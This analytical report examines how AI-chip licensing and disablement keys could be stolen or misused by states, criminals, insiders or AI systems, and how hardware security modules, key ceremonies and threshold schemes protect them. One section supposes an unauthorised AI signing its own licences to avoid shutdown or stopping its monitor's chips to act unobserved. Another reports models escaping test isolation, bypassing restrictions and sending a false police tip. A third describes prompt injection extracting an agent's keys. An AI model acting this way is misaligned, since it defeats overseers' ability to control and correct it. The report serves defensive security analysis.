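Any account of how states would use these keys in a great-power conflict is strategic inference. A disablement key would probably work on a large scale only once, because the victim would notice its chips stopping, cut the channel that carried the commands and, if the chips allowed it, replace the key. If recovery took two weeks, the victim would lose about 4% of a year's computing. That would be a small gain for years of preparation if the aim were to slow a rival's AI research. The key could be much more useful in the first two weeks of a war if the rival's armed forces relied on AI systems running on those chips.

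A state could use a stolen licensing key for years without anybody noticing. If it had also stolen the disablement key from the same regulator, it might hesitate to use that key, because the investigation could expose the theft of the licensing key and leave the state's own restricted chips without licences.

A stolen key would be hard to use as a threat. A country can display a missile and still use it later, but if it proved that it could stop a rival's chips, the rival would know to replace the key. Without proof, the rival might not believe the threat.

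Suppose two countries have each stolen the other's disablement key, and each fears losing its computing first. The victim of a first strike could still retaliate, because an ordinary laptop can sign a stop command. But the attacker could block incoming commands to its own chips just before striking, so the retaliation would fail and whoever moved first would have an advantage. If both countries blocked stop commands as soon as a crisis began, neither key would then be of much use, so the safest time to use one would be before the other side became alarmed.

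Key rotation creates a similar pressure. Regularly replacing keys limits how long a thief can use them, but a government that expects a key it has stolen to stop working next week must decide whether to use it now. A regulator could reduce this pressure by replacing keys on an irregular, unannounced schedule.

An intruder's purpose may also be unclear. If a regulator kept its licensing and disablement keys on the same system, it might not know whether an intruder wanted to run restricted chips or shut down everybody else's. The government would probably investigate in peacetime, but in a crisis it might assume that an attack was coming. Keeping the keys on separate systems would make such a mistake less likely.

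Aarne and Petrie model a related decision, in which two rival blocs have agreed to limit AI development and each must decide whether to break the agreement and race ahead. They assume winning the race is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. On those assumptions, they find a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

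A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. With a 75% chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, if there is no risk of catastrophe. Staying becomes the better choice once that risk exceeds about 11%. If a stolen disablement key raised the first mover's chance of winning to 90%, the threshold would rise to about 26%. The 90% is only an illustration, but any increase in the first mover's chances makes the agreement harder to sustain.

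Aarne and Petrie also discuss giving each bloc an open power to disable much of the others' computing through a licensing system. A country that was falling behind could use this veto to bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology. Unlike a stolen key, the veto would still work after a government revealed it, so it could serve as a deterrent. But if every bloc had to sign each licence, a bloc that stole the others' keys could approve its own chips and still refuse to approve anyone else's, much like a state that secretly bypassed flexHEG's controls and then withheld its signature. Aarne and Petrie warn that others might take drastic action to stop such a state gaining power, and that even the possibility could make an agreement unacceptable to major states.

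### Dependence on foreign chips

A country that imports its AI chips has to worry about the lawful holder of the keys as well as thieves. The exporting country's government might not need to steal a key, because it could order its own regulator or chipmaker to use one. The importing country could retaliate in a similar way only if it stole a key or sold something that the exporter needed just as much.

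In July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In early August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they also had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit such features.

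The accusation is weak evidence that a backdoor exists. The regulator's statement gave little detail, and China has long wanted to replace American chips with its own. Nvidia's denial is not independent evidence against one, since the company had sales to protect. But the episode shows that Chinese officials were willing to treat remote control of imported chips as a security issue, or saw some advantage in appearing to.

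Despite the denial, Chinese owners still depend on Nvidia, which could add a shutdown function in a firmware update. They could refuse all updates, but they would then miss security fixes. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long speculated that the NSA put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. A government might therefore distrust a foreign licensing system even after inspecting its design.

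Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is that it would give a few chip-producing countries, led by the United States, a power over everyone else that importing countries would resist. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, works with its members' consent and cannot switch off their nuclear plants.

If somebody stole Nvidia's firmware-signing key and managed to stop every Nvidia chip, most of the lost computing power would probably be in the United States and allied countries. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China has only about 9% of the world's AI computing power. China might still suffer badly, depending on how much of its own computing ran on Nvidia chips. A state that relied on domestic chips could use the key with much less fear of harming itself.

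American and British services would have similar reasons to seek the keys to Chinese chips. According to The Intercept, the highest-scoring email address in GCHQ's 2010 trial belonged to an employee of Huawei, which now designs China's best-known AI chips.

Fear of foreign control could also encourage importing countries to make their own chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation. Mandatory foreign licensing might have a similar effect. The regulator's key would then control a shrinking share of the world's chips, and the countries that left the system would have less to lose if somebody used the key to shut down the chips still in it.

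## Could criminals, insiders or AI systems obtain the keys?

Criminals and insiders could plausibly obtain a governance key, or get the signatures they want without copying it. AI already makes break-ins easier for human attackers, and an AI system could in principle seek a key for its own purposes. There is no public case of any of them taking a governance key for AI chips, so the evidence comes from other thefts and from tests of AI models.

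These types of attacker can overlap, since a criminal group might bribe an insider and also use AI. Petrie designed the 2025 off-switch mainly to resist a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret $1 billion project with hardware expertise. At $25,000 per chip, that budget would buy 40,000 H100s, so the group could also afford to spend heavily on stealing a key.

| Attacker | Access at the start | Skill needed | Likely motive | Likely use of a key |
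|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | None, so it must break in or recruit someone | High, but the group can hire people or use AI | Money | Selling licences, extortion |
| Insider | Some access to signing systems or firmware | Low to misuse that access, higher to copy a well-guarded key | Money, a grievance, ideology or coercion | Licensing other people's chips, sabotage |
| AI used by a human attacker | Whatever the attacker has | The AI supplies much of it | The attacker's | The attacker's |
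| AI acting without authorisation | Whatever people have connected it to | Depends on the model | Finishing a task, or staying in operation | Licensing its own chips, stopping its overseers' chips |

### Demanding a ransom

A criminal group with a stolen disablement key could threaten to stop a company's chips unless the company paid. It could first stop a few chips to prove that it had the key. Suppose a data centre bought 10,000 H100s for $250 million and expects to use them for four years. A two-week shutdown would waste about $2.4 million of that investment, or $171,000 a day, on top of any lost business. For comparison, the ransomware group that attacked MSI demanded $4 million. Shutting down a hundred such data centres for two weeks would waste about $240 million, but the group would need a way into each one.

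An owner who could get the chips running again within a day would have little reason to pay. The extortion would be much more serious if the group held the only remaining copy of a licensing key for chips with the 2025 design, which cannot accept a replacement key. At the same price per chip, a million of these chips would be worth $25 billion. Even if a government paid for the key's return, the group could keep a copy and use it to sell licences.

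A ransom demand reveals the theft, and licences are easiest to sell while the regulator believes its key is safe, so a group that could do both would probably sell licences until it expected to be discovered and only then demand a ransom. It could also sell the key to a state, which would have its own reasons to keep the theft secret.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The theft is a useful comparison because a cryptocurrency wallet also depends on a private key, which signs each transfer. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denied it. If the FBI is right, the thieves had state backing, and an ordinary criminal group might struggle to match their patience.

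Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describe the company's account of the attack:

1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who their colleagues were.
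2. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a "coding test" that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet developers. One was the engineer they had targeted in June, whose computer held a token for deploying software.
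4. On 29 October, they used the stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes, five wallets sent 233 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers.

If the attackers could make Binance's own service sign for them, they did not have to copy a private key. A regulator's signing service could have the same weakness. The five wallets were "hot wallets", which stay connected to the internet so they can sign at any time. A licensing key for the 2025 design might also have to stay online.

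Binance's quick response in June did not stop the theft. New credentials kept the attackers out for a while, but they still knew whom to target. A regulator that replaced a key after a break-in would have the same problem if the intruders had learned which employees could approve signatures.

The AI tool belonged to Binance, and the human attackers chose the targets. An internal tool with access to many employees' machines can give an intruder on one machine a way to reach the others. A regulator or chipmaker would be safer keeping such tools away from any computer that could request a signature.

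The Binance theft shows how much work attackers will do for billions of dollars, but a licensing key would be harder to turn into money because the thief would have to find customers and keep supplying them. The Binance attackers took cryptocurrency directly, and even they had lost about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, to freezes and interceptions by 3 November.

### Insiders who copy keys or misuse their access

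An insider who copied a licensing key could sign licences for as long as chips accepted the key, even after leaving the job. Insiders could also misuse their authorised access without ever seeing the key. They could request licences for diverted chips from the signing system, or add the chips to an approved data centre's records so that the system licensed them automatically.

Under the 2024 design, an insider with a few minutes of access could sign a year of licences for 10,000 chips in advance. The 475,000 licence files would fit on a memory stick even at a kilobyte each. Under the 2025 design, the insider would have to keep making requests and could get no more licences once their access ended. But requests for 10,000 chips would be only 1% of the daily total if a million chips needed licences.

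An insider could commit sabotage with only brief access to the keys, by signing one batch of stop commands and sending them all at once. A resentful employee might do this even if they expected to be caught, whereas an employee selling licences would want to stay hidden.

A criminal group that expected to earn $100 million from forged licences could pay an insider more than they would earn in a career and still make a large profit. It could also threaten the insider or place one of its own members in the job.

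North Korean agents have used false identities to get jobs at many cryptocurrency projects and pass information to state hackers, according to the security company CertiK, as quoted in Modern Consensus. A national regulator would probably check its staff more carefully than a small cryptocurrency project does. But it would also depend on the chipmaker's employees and on contractors, whose employers might check them less carefully.

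Background checks would not prevent an attack like the one on Binance's second engineer, who appears to have been an honest employee. The attackers needed only the engineer's computer, which already had access to the internal AI tool.

### AI in the hands of human attackers

A human attacker could use AI to find a way into a regulator's or chipmaker's network, write convincing messages to its staff, or look for weaknesses in the cryptography. According to OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), groups linked to North Korea used AI for deepfakes, other deception and automated searches for software flaws in cryptocurrency thefts that year. That account is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of how much AI contributed to the thefts.

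There is better evidence of what AI can do inside a network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path.

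GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts at a UK cyber test, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

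The conditions helped the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, which normally make a public model refuse or limit such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A criminal using the public version would have to get past its safeguards, though a state with its own model could leave them out. A real company might also notice the intrusion and respond.

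The test shows that the best models can break into a carefully secured but unwatched network without human help, though it did not involve governance keys. An AI that took over a regulator's office network could not copy a key kept on a disconnected machine in a vault. But it might reach the people and computers that decide what the key signs, and it could do so cheaply. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts.

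### What an AI could gain by acting on its own

An AI acts without authorisation when it does something that neither its developer nor its user has asked for or allowed. A licensing key would be most useful to such an AI when people were trying to shut it down. If a regulator stopped licensing the chips because the AI had become dangerous, the AI could use the key to sign its own licences and keep running.

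An AI that could run on one server with eight chips would need only eight licences about every eight days under the 2024 design, but about 16,000 signatures a day under the 2025 design. It might also be able to deliver the licences itself, since it would already be running on the server.

Even if an AI had a licence for its chips, people could still cut the power. The AI would need chips that nobody was willing or able to switch off, such as smuggled chips run by a human accomplice or by somebody who did not know what they were running. If it was not already on those chips, it would first have to copy itself to them.

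An AI with a disablement key could stop chips used by its overseers. For example, developers can use one AI to monitor another. If the monitored AI could keep working when its monitor went offline, it could stop the monitor's chips and then act unobserved. Developers could prevent this by making the monitored AI stop whenever its monitor did. The AI could also disrupt its overseers' other work, but it would need the device IDs of their chips to avoid stopping its own chips.

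An AI might also get licences without a key by influencing the people who decide whether to issue them. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an AI agent decide how much computing it gets. They would spend a special currency to support or oppose the agent. For each side, the system would add up the square roots of the contributions and square the total.

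For example, five supporters who gave 4 units each would score (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup>, or 100. One opponent who gave 36 units would score only 36, despite giving more than all the supporters combined. If support exceeded opposition by a set margin, the agent would receive a signed licence for a limited amount of computing.

The agent could not vote, but it could try to persuade voters. A sixth supporter giving 4 units would raise the score from 100 to 144, so an agent could gain a lot by winning a little support from each of many people. Chandra and colleagues call such manipulation the central open problem. They cap the agent's computing at a separately certified safety limit and exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

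### How AI models have behaved

AI models have already entered real systems without permission. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts.

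Anthropic checked its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were doing hacking exercises with their safeguards off. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the models would knowingly attack a real organisation.

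Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incidents as severe. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million records, about 2%, that showed enough sign of internet access. Models without internet access had no opportunity to attack outsiders, so four in 481 million is not a sound estimate of the chance of such behaviour.

The milder incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) may better indicate how an AI would behave in ordinary work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites.

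*Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) describes a research model that was supposed to fill in a mock government form. The form failed to load or the model closed it by mistake, so the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. In another case, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a homicide.

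Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026). When Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the incidents. It judged their impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures were in place.

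Anthropic's October report did not involve governance keys either, and none of its four categories concerns an AI trying to gain computing power or avoid being shut down. But an AI with access to a signing system might issue itself a new licence simply because an expired one would prevent it from finishing its task, even if it had no wish to escape human control.

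## What do hardware security modules protect, and what do they leave exposed?

A hardware security module (HSM) protects a key against copying because it signs messages without releasing the key. It gives much less protection against misuse. An intruder who takes over the computer that sends requests to the HSM can make it sign forged licences that chips will accept.

Petrie recommends certified HSMs as a defence against the theft and deletion of licensing keys. The most cautious owners also keep the HSM off every network and switch it on only for supervised sessions. This works well for a key that signs a few messages a year, but one of Petrie's designs would need billions of signatures a day.

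### A key's life inside an HSM

Few organisations explain how they handle their most important keys. An exception is Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which looks after the root key of DNSSEC, the system that protects the internet's address book from forgery. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) covers the key's whole life ("KSK" stands for key-signing key):

1. **Generation:** staff create the key inside an HSM at a planned ceremony.
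2. **Backup:** they put encrypted copies on two smartcards or two backup HSMs for each secure site, and carry them there in tamper-evident bags. If they lose track of a bag on the way, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it.
3. **Activation:** three of seven outsiders, who have no ties to PTI, insert smartcards to unlock the HSM.
4. **Signing:** a computer sends data to the HSM, which returns a signature.
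5. **Destruction:** after a new key takes over, PTI keeps the old one for 30 days, then erases it at each site's next ceremony.

All the smartcards have the same PIN, 11223344, which PTI prints in the policy, so the security depends on who holds the cards and who can reach the HSM.

Encrypted backups of a key leave the HSM, although people often say the key itself never does. Anyone who decrypted a backup would have the key, so PTI divides the key that decrypts the backups among another group of outsiders.

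Backups are necessary partly because an HSM can erase its own keys. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the root key's HSMs can do this automatically if they detect tampering. That stops a thief who opens the case, but it also gives a saboteur an easy way to destroy a key.

An HSM can also tie a key to one manufacturer. PTI generated a new root key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSM had reached the end of its life, according to a timeline on nog.fi, a Finnish network operators' site. It could start again in 2024 because nobody relied on the abandoned key yet. A regulator whose public key was already built into a million chips would need a safe way to move the private key to another company's HSM.

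### What the FIPS 140-3 levels test

Buyers usually judge an HSM by its validation under FIPS 140-3, the US standard that the H100 met at Level 2. Independent laboratories test each product, and a joint American and Canadian programme validates it at one of four levels. The cryptography is the same at every level, according to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), the latest edition of the international standard behind FIPS 140-3. A higher level mainly makes the device harder to open, spy on or use without permission.

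| Level | What it adds | What it means for a key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms and production-grade parts | Software on an ordinary server can qualify |
| 2 | Visible signs of tampering; separate roles for users | The owner may notice a break-in afterwards |
| 3 | Resistance to tampering; a check on each user's identity | A thief needs more time, skill and equipment |
| 4 | Detection of attempts to break in from any side; protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages | The device should erase the key before a thief reaches it |

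Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* and SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* summarize the lower security levels similarly. Devices can leak information about a key through their timing or power use, and atsec (2019) lists a separate set of tests for such leaks at Levels 3 and 4.

NIST's standard, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". It lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers, but not foreign intelligence services. NIST says it aims to make an attack cost more than it could earn. That is hard to achieve for a licensing key, since smugglers took an estimated $7 billion worth of AI chips into China in 2025.

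Researchers have broken certified devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020, working out the key from tiny differences in how long the module took to sign. Petrie and Aarne found four Level 4 devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these four, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best tamper-resistant enclosures.

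PTI's policy for the root key requires Level 4 for HSMs validated under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, but only Level 3 under FIPS 140-3. ICANN (2026), the non-profit that oversees PTI, says the change allowed it to consider more manufacturers. PTI can accept the lower level because a thief would have to get into a guarded vault before attacking the device. A regulator choosing an HSM now should look for a FIPS 140-3 validation. FIPS 140-2 validations moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, and NIST advises against buying from that list.

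### Copying a key or misusing it

An HSM would not necessarily have stopped the Binance thieves. They got the company's own service to sign their transfers, so the HSM would have received requests from a system with permission to make them.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) studies the same problem in AI agents that sign documents and software for their users. An email containing hidden instructions extracted private keys from one widely used agent framework in under five minutes. If the keys had been in an HSM, the attacker could not have copied them, but might still have tricked the agent into requesting a signature. Computer scientists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

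Sambrook and Sovio put several layers of checks between the agent and the key. In tests on three AI models that sometimes followed hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without the checks and never with them. The tests used a software imitation of an HSM and a small security chip, so the result is evidence about the checks, not about commercial HSMs.

The strongest check compared each document with a hash that the user had approved before the agent started work. Another used a second AI model to judge whether the request matched the user's instructions. That model approved the wrong document in all 60 trials in which the document had a plausible name, such as "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". An AI model that screens licence applications for a regulator might be just as easy to fool, since a smuggler would choose a plausible company name and purpose.

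An HSM still limits the damage from a break-in, because an intruder who can send it signing requests but cannot copy the key can no longer sign licences once the regulator regains control of its systems. Under Petrie's 2024 design, however, the intruder could by then have signed a year's supply of licences.

### The DNSSEC root key ceremony

The internet's domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address. DNSSEC adds signatures so that a computer can detect a forged address. The signatures form a chain that starts with the root key, and computers all over the world hold the public half of that key. As with a licensing key, the root key's owner does not control most of the machines that rely on it.

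PTI uses the root key only about four times a year. The American company Verisign has a separate working key, with which it signs the top-level address records every day. At each ceremony, PTI uses the root key to approve Verisign's keys for the next quarter. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Verisign sends its public keys to PTI, with signatures proving that it holds the private halves.
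2. PTI confirms a hash of the request with Verisign by another route, such as a phone call.
3. At least seven people in four different roles open the room, the safes and the deposit boxes, and unlock the HSM.
4. Staff carry the request to the signing computer on removable media, because no part of the signing system connects to a network.
5. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day period of the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so that they overlap.
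6. PTI returns the signatures to Verisign.

PTI chose these combinations so that, if 5% of the people were dishonest, the chance that a corrupt group could use the key would be less than one in a million.

The ceremony on 12 August 2026 took place in El Segundo, California, and was scheduled for four hours. Staff also destroyed two old HSMs during the ceremony. IANA, the service that PTI runs, provides the script, footage from three cameras, the signing logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system in *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026).

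The outsiders cannot physically stop PTI or ICANN from using the key without them. In an emergency, staff could drill open the deposit boxes, tear the bags and use the smartcards themselves, as a ceremony participant explained in a post for the Internet Society (2015). The outsiders check the bags and boxes at each ceremony so that nobody can do this secretly. A thief who did not mind being discovered might have until the next ceremony, up to three months later, to use the key. With a licensing key, that would be enough time to sign far more licences than a smuggler would need.

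### Could a licensing key stay offline?

With a million chips, Petrie's 2025 design would need 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. At that rate, the licensing key would make about 20 billion signatures for every one the root key makes on its normal schedule.

Other arrangements need far fewer. The table assumes a million chips in every row except the first.

| Arrangement | Signatures a day | Signatures a second | Could the regulator sign in advance? |
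|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC root key | 0.1 | Almost none | Yes |
| 2024 design, 90-day licences | 11,000 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 2024 design, Petrie's example licence (just under eight days) | 130,000 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2025 design, one signature for all of a chip's blocks, twice a day | 2 million | 23 | No |
| 2025 design, one signature per block, twice a day | 2 billion | 23,000 | No |

A regulator that issued 90-day licences could sign a million of them at each quarterly ceremony. Finishing in four hours would take about 70 signatures a second, so the volume would not stop the regulator from keeping its signing key offline.

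Timing is a bigger obstacle. Under the 2025 design, the regulator has to wait for each block's nonce, so a chip that restarted the day after a ceremony would be useless until the next one. Even if engineers cut the number of signatures to one per chip per year, the regulator would still have to sign for restarted chips promptly. The main version of the 2024 design avoids this delay because its licence IDs are predictable.

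Signing in advance has other drawbacks besides the extra time that long licences give smugglers. Chips sold between ceremonies would have to wait for licences, unless the regulator prepared them without knowing who would buy the chips. PTI only has to be able to arrange a ceremony with 30 days' notice, which would be a long delay for the owner of a new data centre. The regulator would also have to store signed licences until they were delivered. A thief who copied them could run any listed chip for another three months, even though the key had never left the vault. PTI has a similar problem, and its rules require staff to keep signatures for future periods confidential.

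### An offline root key and online issuing keys

The usual solution is to split signing between two kinds of key. A root key stays offline and signs certificates, short messages that authorise issuing keys to sign licences for a limited time. The issuing keys sit in online HSMs. DNSSEC works in much the same way, with Verisign using a working key for the daily signing.

For an AI chip, the process would be:

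1. The regulator generates an issuing key in an online HSM.
2. At a ceremony, the root key signs a certificate containing the issuing key's public half and its limits.
3. When a chip needs a licence, the issuing key signs one, and the regulator sends it with the certificate.
4. The chip uses the root public key to check the certificate, and the issuing public key to check the licence.

The regulator could replace an issuing key without changing the root public key in the chips. It could also run many issuing keys at once, which would make it easier to handle 23,000 signatures a second and let each key cover only some of the chips.

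A thief who copied an issuing key could still forge licences until the key's authority ended. Ending that authority is harder on a diverted chip than on a phone or laptop, which can compare the certificate's expiry date with its own clock. Neither of Petrie's designs gives the chip a reliable way to tell the date. If a smuggler could hold the chip's clock at January, the chip would keep accepting an issuing key for years after it expired in February. Petrie and Aarne list a reliable clock as a requirement for flexHEG's rule-enforcing processor, but adding one to each of thousands of tiny security blocks would be difficult.

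The 2024 design could probably use licence IDs instead of a clock, although Petrie does not propose this. For example, one issuing key could sign only licences 1 to 12 for each chip, and the next only 13 to 24. If each licence were capped at Petrie's example allowance, 12 licences would last about three months. A thief who stole the second key could run a diverted chip for that long, then would have to steal the third. The main 2025 design has no licence numbers to restrict, so a stolen issuing key would remain useful unless the blocks gained a clock or permanent memory.

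An attacker could also target the ceremony by having a certificate for their own issuing key signed with the root key. Every chip would then accept that issuing key as genuine. PTI's phone call is meant to catch a request altered in transit, but it would not catch one that an intruder altered before Verisign calculated the hash. The regulator's staff should therefore compare the issuing public key with one they read directly from the HSM that generated it.

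Destroying the root key would not stop chips immediately, because the existing issuing keys could still be used until they reached their limits. Similarly, if PTI found at a ceremony that it had lost its root key, Verisign would have signatures for at least another 33 days, and PTI plans to publish a replacement within 48 hours. A regulator would also have time to respond, but it could keep the chips running past those limits only if they could accept a new root key.

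### Checking what an online HSM signs

Since an online HSM is open to misuse, the regulator needs rules about what it will sign. For each request, the system could check that:

- the chip is on a list of authorised chips
- the chip has not already had its licences for that period
- the allowance is no larger than normal
- the chip has used up its earlier licences

Petrie suggests the last of these to stop owners from stockpiling licences, and would have the chip prove it with an attestation signed by its device key.

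If these checks run on a computer that an intruder has taken over, the intruder can skip them. The regulator should therefore run them inside the HSM, if it allows custom programs, or on a separate machine that is the only one able to contact the HSM. Sambrook and Sovio similarly give the agent that requests signatures no access to the tool that records which document the user approved.

Rate limits can catch some misuse, but a limit on the total number of licences is too crude. Under the 2025 design, the 10,000 diverted chips would add only 1% to the normal volume, so a cap with 1% of spare capacity would let all of them through. A tighter cap would delay honest owners when many chips need licences at once. If a data centre with 100,000 chips lost power, all 100 million of its security blocks would request licences when it returned. Even with a cap 10% above normal volume, the last chip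 would wait about six hours.

Limiting the number of licences per chip works better. Under the 2024 design, a rule of one eight-day licence per chip per week would stop an intruder from signing a year's supply in a few minutes. The intruder would get one licence for each of the 10,000 chips, enough for just under eight days.

People could approve unusual requests, but not every licence. Even if each licence lasted 90 days, spending one minute on each approval would take about 185 hours of work a day, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff would instead approve owners and data centres, and the system would license their chips automatically. An intruder would then try to add chips to the approved list.

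For this reason, the people who decide which chips are on the list should not also run the signing system. Under PTI's strict separation of duties, nobody who helps control the root key may help control Verisign's key, and auditors may not help control either. Petrie's 2024 proposal also separates some duties by having the regulator sign licences and the chipmaker deliver them. The regulator would also need people who can update the programs that check requests. One of them could remove every check at once, so an update should need at least as many approvals as a change to the list of chips.

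## How much do threshold schemes reduce the risk?

A threshold scheme can make a governance key much harder to steal, because a thief has to compromise several holders instead of one. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of compromising each of five holders, and three of them must act together to sign. The thief's chance of being able to sign is then about 0.12% a year, if the break-ins are independent. But thieves took more than $2 billion from three cryptocurrency services that used threshold schemes, mostly by exploiting something the holders had in common.

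In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n holders can produce a valid authorisation. Implementations differ in whether the whole key ever exists in one place.

| Method | What each holder has | Does the whole key exist in one place? | What the chip checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir secret sharing | A share of one private key | Yes, when somebody splits it and whenever the holders sign | One ordinary signature |
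| Separate signatures | A complete private key of their own | No, because there is no single key | At least k signatures from different holders |
| Threshold signatures, such as FROST | A share of one private key | Not during signing, but possibly during set-up | One ordinary signature |

### Splitting a key with a polynomial

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open, but no five can. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution gives each holder a single number instead.

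Shamir's secret sharing works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. For a 3-of-5 scheme, a dealer picks a random parabola whose value at *x* = 0 is the private key, and gives each of the five holders its value at a different nonzero point. Any three holders can then work out the parabola and find the key.

For example, suppose the private key is 17 and the arithmetic wraps around at 101, as in the ECDSA example. The dealer picks 20 and 5 at random to make the polynomial:

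*q*(*x*) = 17 + 20*x* + 5*x*<sup>2</sup>

The five holders receive *q*(1) to *q*(5), which are 42, 77, 21, 76 and 40. If holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, they can calculate:

key = 3 × *q*(1) − 3 × *q*(2) + *q*(3) = 126 − 231 + 21 = −84

In this arithmetic, −84 is the same as 17. A thief with only the first two shares could work out that the key is *q*(3) − 4. But *q*(3) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the key is too, and having the two shares doesn't help the thief guess it.

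The drawback is that the holders have to assemble the key to sign. Shamir describes a cheque-signing machine that accepts cards from any three executives, makes a temporary copy of the company's key, and later destroys the copy. The machine holds no secrets between signatures, but an intruder who tampered with it beforehand could copy the key the next time the machine signed.

Splitting the signing key would protect it for most of the year if a regulator signed licences at quarterly ceremonies, because the whole key would exist for only a few hours a year, in a guarded room. If the regulator signed 23,000 licences a second, the whole key would have to exist all the time, and splitting it would protect only the backups.

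### Counting separate signatures

A designer can avoid this by giving each holder their own key and having the chip count signatures. Petrie and Aarne propose this for updates to flexHEG's rules. The chip stores a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and checks an update as follows:

1. It calculates a hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes a signature and skips it if the signer is not on the list.
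3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted a valid one from that signer.
4. It checks the signature against the hash, using that signer's public key, and adds one to the count if the signature is valid.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the count reaches k, then accepts the update. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

The third step stops one holder from submitting the same signature k times. But the chip only compares names on a list, so it cannot detect whether one company controls several of the holders.

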